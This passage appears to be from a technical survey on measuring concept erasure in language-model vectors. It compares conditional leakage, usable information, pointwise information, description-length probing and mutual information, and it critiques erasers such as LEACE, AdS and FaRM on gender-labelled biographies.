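Marginal leakage is the right measure when nobody should be able to infer gender from the vectors at all. This applies if a company shares vectors with outsiders who know nothing else about the people, or wants every decision based on the vectors to be statistically independent of gender. Gender information carried by proxies counts fully as leakage, and removing it also removes some of the information the task needs.

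Conditional leakage is the better measure when whoever receives the vector already knows the profession, as a hospital hiring nurses does, because the vector can then do harm only through what it reveals about gender beyond what the profession already reveals. Conditional leakage is also better for a researcher who wants to know whether a model uses gender itself, since deleting profession along with gender would make it unclear which deletion caused any change in the model's output.

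Conditional leakage leaves out any concept information that the task label explains, so it is a suitable measure only if that information is legitimate to keep. If Y records a company's past hiring decisions and the company favoured men, an eraser could preserve that preference with zero conditional leakage. A coarse label can instead make the measure count too much. Among surgeons, specialty may predict gender, and probes fitted within the profession will count this as leakage, even though specialty is just another feature correlated with gender, as profession is.

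Measuring within each profession also leaves less data for the probe. Pont and Garth had 21,145 training biographies, but only 1,308 were of female surgeons and 1,127 of male nurses. The smallest professions in the full collection have even fewer biographies of the rarer gender, and testing for conditional independence is hard even with large samples. A low conditional score for a small profession may therefore only mean that the probe had too few examples to learn from.

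## Usable information for a limited class of predictors

After LEACE, a linear probe could recover almost no gender information from the vectors of Pont and Garth's nurses and surgeons, while a neural network could recover nearly all of it. Mutual information can't express this difference, because its value is the same whichever probe is used. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure that also depends on which predictors are allowed. They called it predictive V-information, and later papers also call it usable information.

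### The definition

Let V be a set of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain shape. Xu and colleagues call it the predictive family. Each member f assigns a probability to every concept value z, either after seeing the edited vector, f[x′](z), or with no vector at all, f[∅](z). Then

H_V(Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Z) that any f in V can reach,

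H_V(Z | X′) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X′](Z) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(X′ → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X′).

Both averages are taken over the whole population. The first is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without the vector, which for gender in the biographies is the label entropy of 0.996 bits. The second is the lowest it can reach with the vector. The usable information is the first minus the second. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, because a family that easily predicts Z from X′ may be unable to predict X′ from Z.

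The family must also include predictors that ignore their input. If a member outputs certain probabilities for one vector, some member must output those same probabilities whatever vector it receives, and also when it receives none. Logistic regression with an intercept meets this condition because setting its weights to zero makes its output depend only on the intercept.

If the probe has no intercept, the measure can be too low or too high. Suppose 5% of the examples have the concept, so the label entropy is 0.286 bits, and the vectors are noise centred on zero. The probe can do no better than predict 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example. Subtracting this from the label entropy gives −0.71 bits, an underestimate that could hide a real leak. Now suppose the tester computes the baseline by giving the same probe zeros instead of the vector, so the baseline loss is also 1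 bit. If one coordinate of the real vectors is constant, the probe can use it as an intercept and reduce its loss to 0.286 bits. The measured information is then 0.71 bits, even though the vectors contain none about the concept.

If V contains every possible predictor, its best member is the true posterior, and usable information equals mutual information. With linear regression it becomes a measure of explained variance. Code gender as 0 or 1, and let each predictor output a normal distribution with a variance of ½ and a mean that is a linear function of the vector. In natural units, the negative logarithm of its density is (z − prediction)² plus a constant. Without the vector, the best prediction is the average of Z, and the expected squared error is Var(Z). With the vector, it is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. So

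I_V(X′ → Z) = R² · Var(Z),

where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. For a concept with two values, this is zero exactly when the class means are equal, which is also the condition in the theorem behind LEACE.

### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. A text encrypted with RSA, a common public-key system, has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A program that classifies ordinary English cannot use the encrypted version. Decrypting the text adds no mutual information, but it raises the usable information for that program from about zero to the plain text's level. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information.

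In the same way, a concept can become linearly readable again inside a language model one layer after the edit. Linear predictors cannot use the gender information in the earlier vectors (a, b), where b equals a for men and −a for women. If the next layer multiplies a by b, a linear probe on its output can extract the full 0.996 bits. Erasing all mutual information between a concept and the hidden states would also remove the concept from the output. But LEACE removes only the information that linear predictors can use, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

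A layer cannot raise the usable information if applying the layer and then any member of V is always equivalent to applying some member of V. A linear layer followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so purely linear layers cannot make a concept linearly recoverable after LEACE has erased it. If a tester knows which layers will process the edited vectors, it makes sense to also train probes on those layers' outputs.

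### Linear guardedness in bits

In these terms, linear guardedness means that I_V(X′ → Z) is zero when V contains the log-linear models, which are logistic regression and its multiclass version. An appendix to *LEACE* derives this. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a looser definition, in which an eraser ε-guards the vectors if the usable information is below ε. The paper examines whether someone who sees only a downstream classifier's predictions can still recover the erased concept.

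With four possible answers, this can happen even if every step looks linear. In the vectors (a, b), men are in the upper right and lower left quadrants and women are in the other two. A classifier with four classes can have one weight vector pointing into each quadrant, so that its highest score gives the person's quadrant. The scores are linear functions of the vector, so a linear probe cannot recover gender from them, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. A second linear classifier can then recover gender from the chosen class by assigning two of the classes to men and two to women.

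Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies. They first removed gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary. Log-linear gender classifiers then scored at most two points above the majority baseline. They then trained two classifiers together. The first assigned each vector to one of 2 to 64 classes, and the second predicted gender from that class. The pair recovered almost all the gender information with 4 to 8 classes.

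Training the pair together amounts to training a small neural network on the erased vectors, so the result is unsurprising given that nonlinear probes succeeded against LEACE. Training could also select classes for the first classifier that reveal gender. A classifier trained to predict professions might reveal much less, as happened when Ravfogel and colleagues tried 15 random pairs of professions.

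They prove that when the first classifier has only two answers, its answers on ε-guarded vectors reveal less than ε bits. The proof requires a family whose members output just two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. LEACE does not guarantee zero usable information for that family, so a company that only accepts or rejects applicants cannot rely on this result after applying LEACE. In the earlier example of the narrow and wide classes, ordinary logistic regression has zero usable information about the class, but a company using the linear rule of accepting everyone with x above 1.36 would accept 25% of the wide class and 9% of the narrow one.

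A separate result about accuracy does rule this out. If men and women are equally common and no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, the acceptance rates of any linear rule differ by at most four percentage points. Testing that condition requires finding the most accurate linear classifier, which logistic regression may not find.

### Estimating it on held-out data

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate usable information by training two models and comparing them on new data. For an erasure test, the steps are:

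1. Freeze the eraser and choose the family of probes.
2. Train a probe on edited vectors to minimise cross-entropy, and stop when its loss on the tuning sample no longer falls.
3. Fit the same family without the vector. For gender, this only requires the share of each label in the training sample.
4. On the test sample, average −log₂ of the probability that each model gives to the correct label, and subtract the probe's average from the baseline's.

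If the baseline has a loss of 0.996 bits and the probe has a loss of 0.950 bits, the estimated usable information is 0.046 bits. True usable information is never negative, but when none remains, an estimate can be above or below zero, so Zhang and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.01 bits.

Stopping training early matters more when measuring usable information than when measuring accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth pass, usable information on the test data was at its lowest for all four models, although their accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models began assigning lower probability to the correct answers well before they started giving wrong ones. An overtrained gender probe could therefore yield an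 estimate of zero bits while still predicting gender better than chance.

A probe can also be underconfident. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct label slightly more than half the probability. At 51%, with balanced classes, it is right every time but establishes only 0.029 bits of information. Training a plain logistic regression would increase the weights and so raise that probability, but strong regularisation can keep the weights small. The tester can correct overconfidence or underconfidence by multiplying the probe's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) by one number fitted on the tuning sample.

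### What the finite-sample bound guarantees

Xu and colleagues also limit how far an estimate from n examples can be from the truth. If the logarithm of every probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_n + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match random signs on n examples. It is larger for more flexible families and usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. B must be finite because a probe that gives the correct label a probability of zero has an infinite loss. The bound for linear regression includes the square of the longest vector's length but not the number of dimensions, though vectors with more dimensions tend to be longer.

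The bound is too loose to certify an erasure. Suppose the tester keeps all probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that B is 6.64 bits, and wants 95% confidence. Even without the complexity term, the margin is 0.43 bits for 7,200 examples and 0.11 bits for 100,000. In the earlier calculation for LEACE fitted on 7,200 examples, a linear probe could still reach 63% accuracy, which corresponds to about 0.07 bits and is smaller than both margins. Reducing the margin to 0.01 bits takes about 13 million examples.

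The theorem also applies to a different estimate from the recipe's, one that uses the same sample to choose the best predictor and to score it. That estimate tends to overstate the usable information because the predictor also fits the sample's noise. The recipe's held-out estimate tends to understate it because no trained probe can have a lower expected loss on new data than the best member of its family.

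### A family that is too small, or a probe that trained badly

The difference between the mutual information and what a probe establishes has two parts. If CE(q) is the probe's expected cross-entropy and the family can output the label shares, then

I(X′; Z) − [H(Z) − CE(q)] = [I(X′; Z) − I_V(X′ → Z)] + [CE(q) − H_V(Z | X′)].

The first bracket on the right is the information that no member of the family can use. The second is the information that the best member could use but the trained probe does not. Both quantities are known for the vectors (a, b).

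| Probe | Bits it establishes | Lost because of the family | Lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0.996 | 0 |
| MLP that always gives the correct gender 80% | 0.674 | 0 | 0.322 |

More data would not help the logistic regression. The MLP does not need a larger family, only better training.

With real vectors, nobody knows the size of either loss. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, acknowledge that training a large language model may not find the best predictor in the class. Ethayarajh and colleagues check whether they have enough data by training on growing fractions of it. On SNLI, 80% of the training data gave the same estimate as all of it. A plateau like this suggests that more data would not help, but training may still miss the best predictor. Akbari and colleagues found this with MLPs that stayed at chance where an SVM predicted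 gender.

Comparing nested families can expose a training failure. An MLP with enough hidden units can reproduce any logistic regression, so the usable information for MLPs must be at least as high. If the trained logistic regression extracts 0.05 bits on the test sample and the trained MLP only 0.02, then, apart from sampling error, the trained MLP falls at least 0.03 bits short of what the best MLP could extract.

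### Removing for one family and testing with another

Xu and colleagues applied their framework to fair representation learning, where an encoder learns features that keep useful information but hide a sensitive attribute from an adversary. They point out that this training minimises the information usable by the adversary's family of predictors, which does not necessarily protect the attribute from other families.

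They used three datasets: Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute; German credit, with age; and Heritage Health, with 18 combinations of age and gender. They trained features against each of three families and then attacked each set of features with all three.

- Family A predicts the attribute from a weighted vote of the training examples, with weights that depend on distance.
- Family B contains two-layer MLPs with ReLU units.
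- Family C contains three-layer MLPs with leaky ReLU units, which let a small signal through for negative inputs.

The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance gives 0.5. Each attacker usually scored lowest on the features trained against its own family. In one case, the two groups looked evenly mixed in a two-dimensional plot of features trained against family A, but a two-layer MLP from family B still reached an AUC of 0.857. A tester who used only family A could easily have accepted those features.

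These comparisons keep the attacker fixed and change the features, so a stronger attacker cannot explain the pattern, but they don't separate the two kinds of loss. Family C can approximate family B if its networks are wide enough, so features with no usable information for C should have none for B either. If a two-layer attacker succeeds against features trained to defeat three-layer networks, the likely cause is therefore imperfect training, whereas its success against features trained to defeat family A may be because A was too limited.

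Recent erasure papers make the same distinction between predictor families, but they seldom report the result in bits. Akbari and colleagues object that kernel erasers protect only against linear adversaries in one feature space, which means that usable information is zero only for that family. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* and Simai and colleagues set the strictest goal, zero mutual information, which covers every family. Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the erased code is independent of the concept, which training on finite samples may not achieve, so they still test with probes and report accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger report accuracy and a description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

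He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, state both the class of predictors their erasers protect against and the class an attacker may use. They study image vectors that hospitals might share instead of chest X-rays, and want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. The erasers guarantee protection only against linear attackers on the fitting data, but the attacker may use any kind of model, so the researchers also test nonlinear ones. They score attacks by AUC and warn that a linear score can still be informative by that measure when the class means are equal. After LEACE, a logistic regression trained to its optimum has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, but another linear rule could rank patients better than chance.

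### People whose gender is still readable

Usable information is an average, so a value near zero can hide a few people whose gender remains easy to predict. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a version for single examples, called pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x′ → z) = log₂ g′[x′](z) − log₂ g[∅](z),

where g′ is the family's best predictor with the vector, g is its best predictor without it, and z is the person's actual label. PVI is positive if the vector raised the probability of the correct label and negative if it lowered it. Its average over the population is the usable information.

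Suppose a predictor can still identify gender with 99% certainty from 48 of 2,400 test vectors but can only guess on the rest. With balanced classes, the average pointwise V-information (PVI) over all the vectors is about 0.018 bits, and accuracy is about 51%, only one standard error above chance. But the average PVI over those 48 vectors is about 0.92 bits.

To find such people, a tester should select them by the probe's confidence, which does not depend on their actual label, and then average their PVI. Listing the highest PVIs is less reliable because a probe that guesses at random with 99% confidence is right half the time, and each correct guess has a PVI of 0.99 bits. Selecting by confidence also includes the wrong guesses, which each have a PVI of −5.6 bits and bring the average for random guessing down to −2.3 bits. The 48 exposed people still average 0.92 bits.

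Group averages need similar care. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave BERT only the first sentence of each SNLI pair, which is almost useless for the task, the average PVI was 0.032 bits for pairs in which the second sentence follows and −0.016 for each of the other two labels. These averages nearly cancel out, as they would if the model merely favoured one label. A positive average for women alone could likewise mean that a gender probe favours "woman". Averaging within each profession avoids grouping people by the label being predicted, but a low average may still understate the leakage, because a probe trained only on rappers might find more gender information about them than a probe trained on everybody.

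PVI can also be the outcome variable in a regression. Frey and Ethayarajh used it this way for product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and found that listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 more bits of usable information about an AI agent's choices. After an erasure, a tester could regress PVI on profession and biography length to learn which people's concept information is still exposed.

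PVIs for individual examples become less reliable as usable information decreases. On SNLI, PVIs from different language models correlated above 0.80. On CoLA, a grammar dataset with less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect them to approach zero when no usable information remains. Before concluding that a particular person is exposed, a tester should therefore train several probes on different samples and check that the same person stands out each time.

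## Description length as a measure of how hard the concept is to find

Usable information depends on the best predictor in a family, however many examples it takes to find it. An adversary with a few hundred labelled biographies might never find that predictor. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov propose a measure that includes the effort of finding the predictor. They count the bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the vectors.

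### Sending the labels

Suppose Alice has n edited vectors, one per person, and knows each person's gender. Bob has the same vectors in the same order, but no labels. If Alice ignores the vectors and treats all K possible labels as equally likely, each label takes log₂ K bits to send. This is the uniform code, and for gender it takes one bit per person.

If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe, a label would cost only −log₂ q(z | x′) bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy loss on that example. But Bob can't train a probe without labels. The online code solves this problem by sending the labels in blocks:

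1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and the points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n where the blocks end.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
3. Both of them train the probe on those t₁ examples. They use the same data and seed, so they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses this probe to send the next block.
5. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the following block, and continue until Bob has every label.

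If q_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total cost is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ q_i(z_j | x′_j).

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by this total:

C = n log₂ K / L_online.

In practice, the tester trains the probes and adds up their losses without sending any data. The tester uses every label after the first block to test a probe before using it to train one.

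Here is an invented example with 1,024 balanced labels, before and after an erasure. Losses are in bits per label.

| Labels sent | Loss before | Bits before | Loss after | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 1 (uniform) | 64.0 | 1 (uniform) | 64.0 |
| 65–128 | 0.60 | 38.4 | 1.05 | 67.2 |
| 129–256 | 0.40 | 51.2 | 1.02 | 130.6 |
| 257–512 | 0.25 | 64.0 | 1.00 | 256.0 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.15 | 76.8 | 0.97 | 496.6 |
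| Total | | 294 | | 1,014 |

The vectors still contain information about gender, although the fall in compression from 3.5 to 1.01 suggests almost complete erasure. The loss in the last block is 0.97, which is what a probe achieves if it gives 60% probability to its preferred answer and is right 60% of the time. On 512 labels, 60% accuracy is more than four standard errors above chance. This barely shows in the total because the early probes overfitted their few examples and did worse than the uniform code.

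With more labels, the leakage would also show in the total. Suppose the loss falls to 0.90 on the next 1,024 labels, 0.80 on the following 2,048 and 0.70 on the 4,096 after that. Compression over all 8,192 labels is then 1.27, although the eraser and the vectors are the same. Codelength therefore measures how easily a probe can extract the concept from a given number of examples, not whether the concept is present.

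Codelength also gives a lower bound on mutual information, because the expected saving over the label entropy cannot exceed the mutual information. In the example, the lower bound on leakage is only about 0.01 bits per label from the whole code, but 0.03 from the last block alone. The loss of the best-trained probe is therefore a better test of whether any information remains. Codelength is more useful for questions such as whether an adversary with 500 labels could do much with the vectors.

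### Sending the probe instead

The other option is for Alice to train a probe on all the labels, send Bob its weights, and then send the labels using that probe. Sending every weight at full precision would be very expensive. The variational code reduces the cost by replacing each weight with a probability distribution, so that weights whose exact values matter little take few bits. With a prior α over the weights that both sides agreed on, and a fitted distribution β, the length is

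L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ q_θ(z_i | x′_i).

The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises their sum.

This code can also miss weak leakage in a small sample. Suppose a probe saves 0.03 bits per label but takes 100 bits to describe. With 1,024 labels it saves about 31 bits, so the shortest code doesn't use the vectors. With 10,000 labels it saves 300 bits, so the shortest code includes the probe.

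Voita and Titov tested both codes on real part-of-speech tags and on the random tags of a control task. For ELMo's plain word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took more bits to encode, at 302 kilobits versus 173 with the online code and 267 versus 163 with the variational code. The probe needed many more examples, or a larger network, to learn the random tags.

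They also tried ten probe settings. With these word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight settings, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten. This is good evidence that codelength is stable when the signal is strong, but all ten probes were MLPs, and the signals were much stronger than what usually remains after an erasure. The two codes can also disagree. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for ELMo's second layer than for a version with random weights (55 against 65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits).

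### Choices that change the codelength

The block schedule limits compression because the first block is always encoded at the full uniform rate. Even with a perfect probe, compression cannot exceed n/t₁, which is 16 in the example. If the first block had ended at 512 instead of 64, the limit would be 2, and compression before erasure would fall from 3.5 to 1.7 with the same vectors and the same final probe. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, which allows compression of up to 1,000. In their schedule, as in the example, the last block contains half the labels, so no probe in the code trains on more than the other half.

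The description length depends on the order of the data. If the biographies are sorted by profession, each probe has to predict gender for professions it has not seen. Random order makes the prediction easier, but it also lets a probe recognise authors whose other texts appeared in earlier blocks, so all the texts by one author should go into the same block. The early probes see few examples, so their losses depend on which examples come first. Averaging over several random orders reduces this effect.

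The code length also depends on the probe and its settings. On the earlier vectors (a, b), where gender depends on the product of a and b, logistic regression cannot beat one bit per label. If it also receives the product as an input, the total code length could come close to the 64 bits of the first block. A large network with little regularisation can assign high probability to wrong labels in the early blocks, which lengthens the code for reasons unrelated to the eraser.

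A uniform code is a poor baseline for a rare concept. If 5% of the examples have the concept, the label entropy is 0.286 bits per label, so a probe that has learned only this percentage reaches a compression of about 3.5 on pure noise, the same as the unerased vectors in the example. The tester should either balance the classes or compare the code length with the label entropy.

The eraser needs a separate sample here too. If LEACE is fitted to the same n vectors as the probes, the last probe scores below chance because it trains on one half of them and predicts the other. The code is then longer than the uniform code, which a tester could mistake for especially thorough erasure.

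### Debiased predictions from vectors that still hold the bias

Early studies used compression to examine models trained to make less biased predictions. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied a shortcut in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Debiasing methods train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then train the main model with more emphasis on the examples the weak model gets wrong.

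Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on BERT's vectors to predict whether the words in each sentence pair overlapped. They balanced the labels and trained each model with five random seeds. The last column shows each model's accuracy on sentence pairs where the overlap shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
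| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Released BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing (eight versions) | 3.6–4.9 | 90.9–93.6% | 53.2–75.3% |

The debiased models relied less on word overlap, but word overlap was easier to extract from their vectors. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods increased compression further. Across datasets and types of bias, the models that relied least on the shortcut also tended to have the highest compression. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, though each included only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, however, two methods reduced compression below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

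The 1.4 for random weights is suspiciously high. A probe that is certain and right about a fifth of the examples and guesses on the rest has 60% accuracy, but it loses 0.8 bits per label, so its compression is only 1.25. A likely explanation is mixed units. If the uniform code is measured in bits and the probe's loss in nats, a probe that only guesses has a compression of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Correcting for this would turn 3.2 and 4.9 into about 2.2 and 3.4 without changing the ranking.

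### Compression and bias in a model's decisions

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) asked whether compression could predict bias in a classifier's decisions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict professions from the biographies, using four versions of the training data: the original, two with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and one with names and gendered words removed. They balanced one of the two by repeating examples (oversampling) and the other by dropping some (subsampling).

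They measured bias as a correlation across professions. The correlation is high if the classifier recognises women more reliably than men in professions with many women, and men more reliably than women in professions with few. They then froze the language model, retrained only the final classification layer on the original data, and measured the bias again.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
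|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to be the most successful method until the researchers retrained the final layer, which brought most of the bias back. Subsampling had hardly changed compression, which correctly indicated that gender was still easy to find in the vectors. The researchers trained the probes on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so the probes couldn't simply have used profession as a proxy for gender.

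Before retraining, compression explained between 0.1% and 35% of the variation in nine measures of bias. After retraining, it explained between 5% and 57%, with increases for eight of the nine measures. This evidence is useful but modest, because the models came from only four kinds of training data, and random seeds account for the rest of the variation. Results were stronger on a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, where compression explained 82% of the variation in the main bias measure before retraining and 71% afterwards.

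In that second task, the probes had to predict a profession's stereotypical gender, and Orgad and colleagues introduced the professions gradually so that the probes could not succeed by memorising them. The released RoBERTa had a compression of 0.96 on this task, which means its code was longer than the uniform one. On the biographies, its compression was 10.12. Even a RoBERTa with random weights reached 5.61 on the biographies, more than the model fine-tuned on the original data did. The biographies contain pronouns, which an untrained network can pass on to its output, so high compression doesn't show that a model has learned anything about gender.

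In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) then kept the same profession classifiers and changed only the texts used to measure compression, taking the vectors from WinoBias, a set of sentences written to test gender stereotypes. For one fairness measure, the squared correlation with compression was 0.567 on the biographies and 0.025 on WinoBias. None of the other measures correlated with compression on WinoBias either. They advise measuring compression on data close to the model's actual task. For an eraser, that means the kind of text it will process in use, since a codelength measured on other text may have little to do with the harm the eraser is meant to prevent.

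### The codelengths of AdS and FaRM

Two papers from the same period introduced erasers and reported codelengths as evidence of erasure. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdS, which adds a small "scrubber" network after BERT and trains both to make an adversary as uncertain as possible about the concept. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduced FaRM, which replaces the adversary with the rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the vectors themselves at a fixed precision. Training raises the average rate within each gender and lowers the rate of all the vectors together, so that neither group forms a tighter cluster than the whole.

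Each cell of the table gives the codelength, apparently in kilobits, followed by the probe's improvement over the baseline in points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. An eraser should make the codelength long and the improvement small.

| Task and concept | Fine-tuned BERT | AdS | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment, dialect | 176.2 / 18.4 | 290.6 / 5.2 | 296.5 / 0.2 |
| Tweet mention, dialect | 199.2 / 28.7 | 270.3 / 21.7 | 324.8 / 0.3 |
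| Tweet mention, gender | 267.6 / 15.1 | 313.9 / 4.9 | 312.4 / 0.0 |
| Tweet mention, age | 295.4 / 7.4 | 315.1 / 1.1 | 312.6 / 0.0 |
| Profession, gender | 448.9 / 8.3 | 449.5 / 3.1 | 460.3 / 7.4 |

In the last three rows, the eraser with the longer code also has the larger lead, so the two measures disagree about which eraser is better. On the biographies, FaRM looks better by codelength but worse by F1. AdS cut the probe's lead there by more than half but lengthened the code by only 0.1%. Before any erasure, fine-tuning BERT to predict professions had lengthened the code from 27.6 to 448.9.

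The codes are also too long. The biographies' training set has about 257,000 labels, so the uniform code is 257 kilobits, but AdS's code takes 449.5, or 1.75 bits per label. On the tweets labelled with gender or age, AdS's codes take close to two bits per label. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi combined age and gender into four classes, FaRM's code took 3.9 bits per label, compared with two for the uniform code. Overconfident probes could explain some of this, but they probably wouldn't produce almost the same factor of two in both cases. Counting labels twice would produce that factor. If the researchers scored each probe on all the labels up to the end of its block, instead of only the new ones, the usual schedule would roughly double the codelength for vectors that reveal nothing. Whatever the cause, dividing the uniform codelength by these figures would not give a meaningful compression.

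### What later tests found in AdS and FaRM

Further tests of AdS found much more leakage than the first ones, even without a stronger type of probe. The original evaluation tested dialect only when the task was sentiment. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained AdS on the mention task, a probe still beat the baseline for dialect by 21.7 points. When they had AdS remove age and gender together, probes for either label alone beat the baseline by about two points, but a probe for the combination beat it by 9.1. This is possible because a vector that records only whether someone is either a young man or an old woman can reveal neither age nor gender by itself, yet still rule out two of the four combinations.

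The codelengths for these combinations are hard to trust. The combined labels include each person's age, so encoding them should take at least as many bits as encoding age alone. But for fine-tuned BERT, the reported codelengths are 117.2 for the combination and 196.4 for age.

FaRM did much better in these tests, with a lead of at most 0.7 points for the combination. But all of these scores come from scikit-learn's standard MLP, the small network that Simai and colleagues warn can underestimate leakage. There is also a gap in FaRM's objective. For n vectors of dimension d, the columns of a matrix V, and a precision ε, the rate is

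R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) VVᵀ).

The vectors v and −v both contribute vvᵀ to this formula. If every man's vector were v and every woman's were −v, the rate within each gender would equal the overall rate, so the erasure term would be optimal, but a linear probe would still predict gender perfectly. Training on the tweets evidently did not produce this result, but the objective does not prevent it, so FaRM needs testing with linear probes as well as several kinds of nonlinear ones.

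FaRM's results without a task to preserve were less consistent. On vectors from DeepMoji, probes predicted dialect with 54.2% accuracy when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, 69.9% in the 60% split, 69.0% in the 70% split, and 52.1% in the 80% split. A correlation with sentiment can't explain why leakage rose and then fell. FaRM or the probe may have trained badly in some runs.

A longer code also doesn't mean a concept is nearly gone. On GloVe word vectors, INLP raised the codelength for gender from 0.1 to 8.6, but an MLP still predicted gender with 86.3% accuracy. FaRM raised the codelength to 24.6 and lowered accuracy to 53.9%.

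### Recent use

Researchers still use codelength to test erasers, as Saillenfest and Lemberger did in 2025. Work on explanations raises a related concern about complexity. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations that highlight the words behind a model's answer reveal if the model relied on a supplied document or on its own memory. One of its scores is the mutual information between the highlights and the model's choice, divided by the entropy of that choice. The paper also uses a second score because mutual information does not account for complexity.

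An erasure test is more informative if it reports the loss for each block as well as the total, along with the schedule, the number of labels and the probe's settings. The tester should also compute the code length for shuffled labels, using the same vectors, blocks and probe. In the invented example, shuffled labels might take 1.12, 1.08, 1.05 and 1.03 bits per label in the four blocks after the first, for a total of 1,070 bits. The erased vectors' code of 1,014 bits looked like chance compared with the uniform code of 1,024, but it is 56 bits shorter than the code for shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the vectors.

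## Estimating mutual information between representation and concept

Mutual information depends only on the vectors and the labels, whereas accuracy, usable information and codelength also depend on the probe. It is zero exactly when the vectors and labels are independent, so it is the natural target for an eraser meant to defeat every possible adversary. However, it is hard to estimate from a sample, and a tester cannot confirm that it is close to zero without assuming something about the data.

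### Edits that lose no information

Suppose an "eraser" scrambles the vectors with a complicated but invertible function. Every probe might fall to the majority baseline. But X′ is computable from X and X from X′, so the data-processing inequality holds in both directions:

I(X′; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) and I(X; Z) ≤ I(X′; Z).

An invertible edit leaves the mutual information between representation and concept unchanged, so it removes no concept information, even if no real adversary could find the inverse. Estimates of mutual information don't share this invariance. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) passed correlated normal variables through trained invertible networks. The true mutual information stayed the same, but all the estimators they tested became much less accurate.

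Pimentel and colleagues applied an argument from invertibility to BERT. If no two sentences produce the same BERT vectors, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. BERT's output would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

The same reasoning poses a problem for erasers. The biographies' gender labels come from pronouns, so the text determines the label. If no two biographies share an edited vector, an observer with a complete list of biographies and their vectors could look up everyone's gender. The mutual information would still be 0.996 bits after LEACE, or after any other deterministic eraser that keeps the vectors distinct. To lower it, an eraser would have to add random noise or give some men and women the same vector. Simai and colleagues assume a setting where men and women can share a vector. In their ideal case, every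 code occurs with every value of the concept.

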